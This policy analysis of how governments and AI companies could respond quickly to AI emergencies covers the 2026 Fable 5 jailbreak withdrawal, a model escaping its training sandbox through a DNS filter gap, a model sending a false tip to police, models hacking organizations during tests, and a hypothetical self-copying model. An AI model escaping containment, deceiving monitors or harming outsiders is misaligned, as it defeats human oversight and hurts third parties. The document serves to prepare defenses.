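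The **EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to have a written policy for managing severe risks. Such policies are voluntary in most other places (Fortune, July 2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, impose fines, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can require new safeguards once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it may hold a formal dialogue with the company first. Because these powers are so new, nobody knows how quickly it could complete these steps in an emergency.

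AI laws in **California** and **New York** mainly require developers to provide information. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator. Both states can fine companies, but neither law lets them order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

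| Factor | UK institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Tests models that companies share | Tests models that companies share | Can demand documents and run evaluations | Gets incident reports and summaries of companies' risk assessments | Will get incident reports |
| Reporting deadline | None | None | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
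| Evidentiary standard | None, as it only advises | None published | "Serious and substantiated concern" for new safeguards | A breach of the law, proved in court | A breach of the law, proved in court |
| Decision authority | Ministers | The commerce secretary, for export controls | The Commission | The attorney general and the courts | The attorney general and the courts |
| Strongest power | Advice | Advice; another Commerce office can restrict exports | Withdrawal of a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
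| Slack | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Over 125 staff (2025) | An emergency agency that also handles fires and earthquakes | A new office |

The staff and budget figures are one or two years old. They also measure total rather than spare capacity, which was the problem with counting German hospital beds. A testing team that is fully booked with planned evaluations has little spare capacity, however large it is. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, thinks the US government was badly short of spare capacity in June. PYMNTS quoted him as saying there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts".

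### Incident-reporting deadlines

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to people's health or property.

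All of these deadlines, like those in California and New York, start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. If nobody notices an incident for 60 days, the report is due on day 63 in New York and day 75 in California.

The definitions also leave a lot out. California's law covers theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that escapes onto the internet and hurts nobody may not count. A narrow definition makes sense because an emergency agency that gets thousands of trivial reports will stop reading them. But if the threat is building slowly, a regulator would want to see near misses.

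Voluntary disclosure is supposed to fill that gap, but Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI argued at a panel on AI containment failures that it has proved insufficient.

### The June 2026 model withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Two months later it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. The times below are US Eastern and come from Anthropic's statement, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

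| Time (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have jailbroken the model |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department letter banning access for all foreign nationals |
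| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government made its decision less than a day after the warning, and the decision took effect within five hours. Very few decisions in the pandemic were nearly as fast.

The government moved quickly mainly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, already had delegated power to act. BIS can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). The action also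 took effect quickly because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. The government couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

The response looks slower if it is measured from April, when the government learned of Mythos's abilities. By that measure, recognition took about two months, and it happened because a company phoned the White House. CAISI's own tests apparently hadn't prompted concern. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the planned release date several times and that the government didn't object. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

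Ending the restriction took 18 days, and a likely reason is that officials disagreed about the conditions for lifting it. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems, according to DW. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases.

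### The government's reasons and the evidence

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Sacks instead said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of talks.

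These reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak would matter more if foreign intelligence services could use it. The dispute is about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. When the company later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit.

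Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others reached similar conclusions. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter supporting the company. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Yet Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said CAISI is where such assessments happen. The government hasn't published its assessment, and without reading it, it's hard to see how both accounts can be right.

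The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the evidence for this is unknown. Outsiders also can't tell how much the export controls had to do with an older dispute, in which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls.

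The evidence could have justified a short pause but not a long one. Suppose a serious jailbreak would do 100 units of harm, a pause would prevent all of it, and each day without the models would do 1 unit of harm. Under the rule for reversible measures, a three-day pause to check Amazon's report makes sense if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 3 percent. An 18-day pause makes sense only if the chance is above 18 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why officials needed stronger evidence to keep the models offline than to take them down.

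Nobody had agreed in advance how severe a jailbreak must be for a government to act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a severity scale. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

### A borrowed power

The Commerce Department put an existing law to a new use, which makes this a case of bricolage. Critics across the political spectrum accept that the department acted fast but object that the law fitted the problem badly and that no outsider could check the decision.

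Export controls restrict foreigners, although people of any nationality can use a jailbreak. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everybody, including Americans. The export control also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls that reach a company's staff can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Solomon Islands government also had to use a broader measure than it needed in 2020, when it could close its borders only by declaring a full constitutional emergency.

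It isn't clear that the law applied. Lutnick relied on a 2018 power to control emerging technologies, which the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. People who use a model online receive its answers, while its weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't an export, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. He thinks export law fits the weights best, though controlling them wouldn't restrict ordinary users. He thinks it arguably also covers answers that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed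 a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already applied. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on these grounds.

The department also acted by private letter and gave Anthropic no details of its concern. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that such letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence and called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the administration's "fastest and least answerable instrument". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that acting only after release disrupted customers everywhere.

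Martijn Rasser argues that officials reach for blunt tools because the US has no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This seems right, and it partly excuses the officials. If they believed Sacks's account on the afternoon of 12 June, they could only send the letter or do nothing.

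Using export controls once also made it possible for the government to limit a model's release without them. On 26 June OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls acted as a threat to every other developer. Kessler more or less agreed, telling Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". OpenAI said such reviews weren't sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

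Fear of the government could make companies more cooperative or more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that they may become less open with officials about future models. That would seriously hurt bodies like CAISI and the UK institute, which depend on companies' voluntary cooperation for most of what they know.

The UK institute could also lose its early access to American models if the administration's voluntary framework bars participating companies from sharing models with other governments. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but hasn't published it, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes this as an open question.

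### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model that was supposed to practise searching on a stored copy of the web got onto the internet during training. It found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

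A rule that OpenAI had adopted in August helped. The company had stopped some training for two weeks that summer, after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then introduced monitoring tools that must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run (Fortune (2026)). This reverses the usual burden of proof, because staff must pause if they are still uncertain. Pausing a single training run has little downside, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms.

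OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). Training resumed on 1 October, this time offline. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day suspension, counted from the day of the incident. The wider pause may have been shorter, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to 25 September, the day the company made it public.

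The weak point was the last interval, from decision to effect. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI has since reported, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would make the decision by far the slowest step, because staff have up to half an hour to rule out a false alarm.

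These are the company's own figures, which outsiders can't check, and they cover only what the monitors detect. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can miss things.

OpenAI decided when to start this pause without an order from any regulator, and it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Donald Trump had said that week that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes". OpenAI was therefore both judging the threat and paying for the response, much as Sweden's health agency did in 2020. A company in that position can act within minutes because it needs nobody's permission, but it has a financial reason to conclude that the danger has passed.

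OpenAI's broader written trigger has been harder to apply. In its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, until suitable safeguards exist. One sign of that level is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human help. Fortune reported in July that some safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might already have met that standard. Deciding whether a model has met it takes judgment, unlike checking whether an alert has gone unexplained for 30 minutes.

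### The false tip in Philadelphia

Other incidents went unnoticed for much longer. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The company made the case public in October.

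The police had the tip from the start, but it went to their spam folder. This limited the harm, but the police also lost a chance to notice that something odd had happened. Even an officer who read the tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI model.

Poor sense-making caused the delay, and no reporting deadline would have helped much. The tip injured nobody, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident under California's law. If it were, Anthropic's 15 days to report it would have started only once the company knew about it.

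Such cases are hard to find because they are rare. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organizations during security tests, which it discovered by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the organizations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报. At three cases in 141,000 runs, a random check of 1,000 runs has only about a 2 percent chance of finding one. Companies therefore need automated monitoring of every run, and it has to look for the right behavior. OpenAI caught its September escape in 15 minutes, but five days later it disclosed that it was still reviewing how its agents had behaved on US government websites during the summer.

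We don't know how much of the two months in the Philadelphia case passed before Anthropic found the tip, and how much passed between finding it and telling the police. If finding it took most of the time, the remedy is better monitoring. A reporting deadline that covers minor incidents would have made a difference if Anthropic knew about the tip for weeks. Only Anthropic's internal records could show when its staff first had the chance to see it. The number of cases that remain undetected is also unknown.

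## Designing an AI governance body for speed

Several groups had proposed remedies for these gaps before the incidents of 2026. They mostly agree on better reporting and regular drills, but disagree about whether a government should be able to give AI companies orders in an emergency.

### Existing proposals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle a model escaping human control, a powerful model being stolen, or users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first scenario, a company lets a new model do much of its AI research, which then moves about ten times as fast. The company's safety staff fear that the model will soon be able to hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data center. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call. The paper's recommendations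 include a hotline staffed by AI specialists, inspectors who work inside AI companies, and an emergency unit that can alert national security advisers.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a model gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

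*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes ways to prepare the US government without adding much regulation. It would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and have officials plan for specific scenarios. It would keep mandatory testing and disclosure as a fallback if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, goes further in *Preparing for AI security incidents* (2025). It wants the UK's planned AI bill to let the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to Gevao's law-firm summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. TIME thought other countries with limited jurisdiction could adopt the idea. The UK still lacked such powers in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails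 for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety law. There was no mandatory incident reporting, for example, and no power to halt a model's deployment.

The most concrete draft is *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centers or the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life.

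Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs that the power would also apply "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". But his draft requires a compromise to have already happened, so it might not cover a dangerous model that hasn't broken into anything yet.

| | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | CNAS | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Sobel |
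|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Interviews, hotline, inspectors | Shared warning signs, tracking of computing power | Whistleblower protection, a stronger CAISI | Mandatory incident reports | Six-monthly reports on possible causes |
| Trigger | "Red lines" tied to plans | Escalation rules at each developer | Plans for specific scenarios | An acute incident | A compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
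| Main response | An emergency unit that coordinates departments | Rapid containment by developers | Coordination between agencies and companies | Orders to companies | Shutdown |
| Practice | Regular drills | Regular exercises at developers | Exercises with companies and nonprofits | Regular tests with leading companies | Drills required of data centers |

The use of export controls against Fable 5 was the kind of blunt intervention that CNAS wanted to avoid, so it weakens the case for leaving emergency orders out of the law.

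### Who watches, and whom they can alert

Taiwan's officials spotted COVID-19 on an internet forum, but the first signs of an AI emergency will usually be in a company's private logs. A governance body can require companies to report incidents, place inspectors inside them, or protect employees who come forward. Company reports cover only what the company has noticed. Inspectors may find what it missed, but after years at the same company they may be reluctant to embarrass it. Employees know about internal disagreements that no official report would mention, but one person's account is hard to check. All three channels seem worth having because each fails in different circumstances.

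The definition of an incident also matters. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a developer would first write a "national security case", an argument that its model is safe to release. It would then have 24 hours to tell the government about any event that weakens a claim in it. This would cover escapes that hurt nobody, which California's law may not. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it paused training in September 2026. The drawback is that companies would write the claims themselves, and it is hard to show that an event weakens a vague claim.

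To avoid the conflict of roles that Sweden's health agency had, watchers in an AI body should be able to alert someone outside it who must answer within hours. Britain has moved in this direction. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI committee of ministers, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on growing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A committee can follow slow threats, but watchers also need a named person they can phone at any hour with an urgent warning.

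### Triggers, deputies and expiry dates

The FDA avoided arguments over COVID-19 vaccines by publishing its standard before it saw any results. An AI body could likewise publish a schedule of triggers and orders in advance, starting with orders that impose little burden and can be reversed. The entries here are illustrative, except for the first trigger, which copies OpenAI's own rule.

| Evidence | Order | Who can give it | Lapses after |
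|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can't explain an alert within 30 minutes | Pause the run, save the logs, call the governance body | The developer's shift manager | 24 hours |
| A model has reached outside systems without permission | Suspend the accounts and machines involved | Any two of four named officials | 3 days |
| Government tests confirm a dangerous failure of safeguards | Restrict access to the model | The body's head | 7 days |
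| An AI-driven attack is disrupting essential services | Shut down all or part of a data center | A minister | 7 days |

Triggers this specific may miss something new, so the schedule could include a general clause that covers unforeseen events but allows only the first two orders. Setting the thresholds too low would overload officials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of 429 cyber incidents as "nationally significant" in its 2025 review, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A trigger set at that level would activate about four times a week.

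The body also needs a rule for when its head is unavailable. Boris Johnson spent part of April 2020 in intensive care while his foreign secretary stood in for him. Suppose each senior official has a 70 percent chance of answering a call within half an hour at night. If only the head can decide, there is a 30 percent chance of no decision in that half hour. If any one of three people can decide, the chance falls to 0.3^3, or about 3 percent, but then one mistaken person can act alone. Requiring two of four people to approve a decision leaves about an 8 percent chance of delay and adds a second opinion. These figures assume that the officials miss calls independently, which wouldn't hold if an attack took down the phone network. Deputies who have the authority to decide may still wait for the boss, so the rule should set a time limit after which they must decide.

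Hungary's 2020 law, which let the government rule by decree indefinitely, is the standard example of why emergency powers need expiry dates. Sobel would require the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, but he sets no end date for the order. Under his proposal, a data center could reopen only after it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. This condition makes sense after a real emergency, but it would prolong a mistaken shutdown. An order with an expiry date could lapse while the threat continues, but officials could renew it, ideally with new evidence and the approval of someone who didn't sign the original.

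### Staff and computing power in reserve

People who can evaluate an advanced AI model are scarce and take a long time to train, like intensive care nurses in 2020. Keeping one on duty around the clock, 168 hours a week, takes five or six full-time staff once holidays and sickness are included. A small body could instead share a government control room, whose staff would answer the phone and wake a specialist at home. This costs less but might add half an hour to the response time.

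Extra computing power can shorten an evaluation. If a set of tests takes 1,000 machine-hours and the tests can run in parallel, 10 machines would finish in 100 hours and 200 machines in five. The body could own the machines, pay a cloud company to free up machines on demand, or run the tests on the developer's computers under supervision. The last option avoids moving the model's weights but relies on the company under investigation.

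Managers may gradually use up either reserve on planned work. The UK government has put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. None of it will be spare in an emergency unless someone sets part aside.

### Departures from procedure and draft laws

Like the RECOVERY trial, an AI governance body could set a few fixed rules and leave the rest flexible. Whoever leads the response could skip consultations and normal purchasing rules, but would always need a second signature and a record of decisions. Another fixed rule should be that staff don't rely on a model under investigation to analyze its own logs. Too many fixed rules would bring back delays, but without enough of them, records could be lost or staff could favor particular companies.

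The EU was able to base its recovery fund on an earlier design. Similarly, a government can keep a finished AI bill ready, or it can pass a broad law and leave ministers to fill in the details later. Britain chose the second option in August 1939 with the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act. By the end of the war, the government had made 377 regulations under the Act, according to *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026). A broad law lets a government act quickly, but it moves much of the lawmaking from parliament to ministers. Sobel's amendment is similar in that it says regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so even if Parliament passed it, ministers could decide not to create the power.

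China has focused on guidance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in 2024 and issued it in September 2025.

International agreements take longer to draft. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis agreements while there is less urgency and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty for the approval stage. But the Pandemic Agreement's negotiators also deferred their hardest question, and countries still can't sign it. Chatham House also suggests extending existing crisis protocols, such as those of the Financial Stability Board, to AI-related shocks, which looks easier. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US and China prepare ways to verify compliance with an agreement before they need one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies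 asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### A model escapes on a Friday evening

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from a company's computers to rented cloud servers at 6 pm on a Friday. The durations below are assumptions.

The first governance body has none of these provisions. The company's engineers confirm the escape by 9 pm on Friday. Nobody has to call the government that night, so executives and lawyers investigate for a day and email the body at 9 pm on Saturday. A specialist reads the message at 9 am on Sunday. Officials request logs, argue about whether an escape that has hurt nobody is an emergency, and agree at 3 am on Monday that it is. The minister, who is abroad, approves action at 11 am. Lawyers need until 7 am on Tuesday to find a legal basis and write an order. The cloud companies then work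 out which servers to switch off, and they finish at 10 pm, 100 hours after the escape.

The second body has every provision. The engineers again confirm the escape by 9 pm, but the company must report it within an hour, so it calls the control room at 10 pm. A specialist joins at 10:30 pm, gets the logs in an agreed format, and finds at 12:30 am that the evidence meets the written trigger. Two of the four named officials approve the order by 1 am, and a lawyer completes the template by 1:30 am. The cloud companies have practised carrying out such an order and finish at 4:30 am on Saturday.

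| Step | Hours without provisions | Hours with provisions | Hours saved | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company confirms the escape | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| It tells the body | 24 | 1 | 23 | Duty to report within an hour |
| A specialist sees the report | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 | Specialists on call |
| Officials judge the evidence | 18 | 2 | 16 | Written trigger and agreed log format |
| Someone decides | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | Named deputies |
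| Lawyers issue the order | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 | Order authorized beforehand |
| Cloud companies carry it out | 15 | 3 | 12 | Rehearsed contacts |
| **Total** | **100** | **10.5** | **89.5** | |

In this case, the duty to report saves the most time, but only because its deadline is shorter than the 24 hours the company already takes to report.

The second-largest saving, from the ready-made order, is less certain. If the first body's lawyers had started drafting on Sunday morning, when the specialist read the message, they would have finished before the minister decided. The ready-made order would then have saved at most half an hour or so of waiting for the finished paperwork.

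If the number of copies of the model doubled every 12 hours, the first body would face about 320 copies by the time it acted, and the second would face about two. Adding only the reporting duty would cut the first body's total time to 77 hours, by which point there would be about 85 copies.

A fixed deadline changes the comparison. Suppose that after 12 hours a copy reaches a country that won't cooperate. No single provision would then make the first body fast enough. The second body would need all of them, because losing even the named deputies, which save the least time, would slow it from 10.5 hours to 18.

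The most optimistic assumption may be that confirming the escape takes three hours. If discovery took weeks, as it may have with the false tip in Philadelphia, the difference between the two bodies would hardly matter.

### How far the pandemic lessons apply

Lessons about deputies, phone numbers and pre-drafted orders probably apply well to AI governance, because they concern how officials work. Lessons that depend on how a virus spreads are less reliable.

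Only a few companies can see what happens inside an unreleased AI model, whereas doctors around the world could see COVID-19 patients, and any well-equipped laboratory could study the virus once Chinese scientists had published its genome. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checks, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use. If a company doesn't share what it knows, a government therefore can't make up for it by watching public sources more closely.

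It may also be unclear whether AI is involved. A laboratory test can identify a virus, but an AI-driven attack may look like ordinary hacking or a technical fault. Investigators were still looking for the cause of an attack on the UK's work and pensions department in late 2026 when Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. Emergency orders should probably depend on the damage and how fast it is spreading, so that officials can issue them before proving the cause.

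An AI emergency can grow much faster than COVID-19 did. A day's delay in early 2020 meant perhaps a quarter more infections, but if copies of a model double every 12 hours, a day's delay means four times as many copies. At that speed, a governance body has to consult others before the emergency or after it issues its first order. But some AI threats may build slowly, and a body that trains only for sudden escapes could miss them.

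A country could reduce its own COVID-19 infections even if its neighbors did nothing, but it can't order anyone to delete copies of a model on foreign servers. A company that still holds the only copy, however, can end access worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. No government could do that to a virus. Acting before the weights leave the company is therefore especially valuable, which is why Wasil and colleagues include protecting the weights in their emergency plan.

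Finally, many epidemiologists misjudged COVID-19 even though they had SARS, MERS and many influenza outbreaks to learn from. AI planners have a handful of recent incidents, none catastrophic. Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data on how quickly agencies report and coordinate, but not on how an escaped model would behave. Planners can't estimate the probability in the threshold rule from past frequencies, so any number they choose will be partly a guess, and triggers should be easy to revise after each incident or exercise.

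### Objections to emergency powers

Most alarms would be false. Suppose a body gets 200 reports a year, two of them about real emergencies, and its trigger picks up 95 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the others. It would activate about 12 times a year, and about 10 of those would be false alarms. That is tolerable if the response is to save logs and run tests overnight, but not if it is to take a widely used model offline each time. The false alarms are a good reason to start with small orders and to publish how many there were.

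Governments could abuse the powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK government proposed a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Expiry dates, published reasons and court review can limit abuse without slowing the first order, but it matters how they are drafted. For example, Sobel's amendment lets the High Court cancel requirements and award compensation, but it spells out a company's right to go to the court only for enforcement action, not for the shutdown order itself.

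Industry capture is harder to prevent. CNAS notes that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, so officials depend on them for evidence and perhaps for their next job. Urgency increases this dependence because officials have less time to get a second opinion. A body can employ its own testers, rotate its inspectors and keep company staff out of the final decision. Restricting which jobs officials can take afterwards would also help, but might deter the people the body most needs to hire. Companies could also try to harm rivals by reporting their models. A three-day limit would reduce the damage while government testers checked the claim.

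Ministers may also be afraid to use a drastic power. Shutting down a data center could cut off hospitals and banks that rent space in it, so a minister who isn't sure will probably wait. Smaller orders are easier to give. It would also help to provide compensation for mistaken orders and to require ministers to explain within a day why they didn't use an available power.

The UK government objects for a different reason, arguing that a national kill switch wouldn't work. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, making a similar point.

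They are right about a dangerous model under development abroad. Their argument is weaker for an attack that runs on servers in Britain, because switching those servers off could at least give defenders time. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, called them a "vital safety net" for such cases (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government doesn't seem to oppose every emergency power. A week before the government rejected the kill switch, ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

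A shutdown mechanism could become a target. In a June debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. If officials could switch off data centers remotely, a hacker might be able to do the same. Sending the order over a secure channel to staff on site, who verify it before acting, would be safer. This adds minutes but removes the need for a remote switch.

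### What only practice can build

A legislature can create a reporting duty, name deputies, authorize orders and set expiry dates, and a budget can pay for specialists and computing power. But neither can make a junior analyst willing to wake a minister over a possible false alarm, or give a company's engineers a reason to trust the official who calls them.

Britain learned from its War Book, a plan listing what each department should do at the outbreak of war, that an emergency plan needs staff who have worked with it before. Mason quotes Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant in 1939, who called it a fallacy that the War Book could be run "by people who had no previous dealings with it". South Korea's fast start on COVID-19 testing also owed much to its earlier practice with Zika.

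A body also loses the experience gained in exercises as staff leave. If a quarter leave each year, only 42 percent of those who took part in an exercise are still there three years later (0.75^3). Annual exercises would keep that share at or above 75 percent. A law can require exercises, as Sobel's amendment does for data centers, but people can still treat them as a formality. A useful exercise would start without warning on a weekend, include the cloud companies, and exclude the body's head. The body could also time each step and replace the assumed hours in the table with measured ones.
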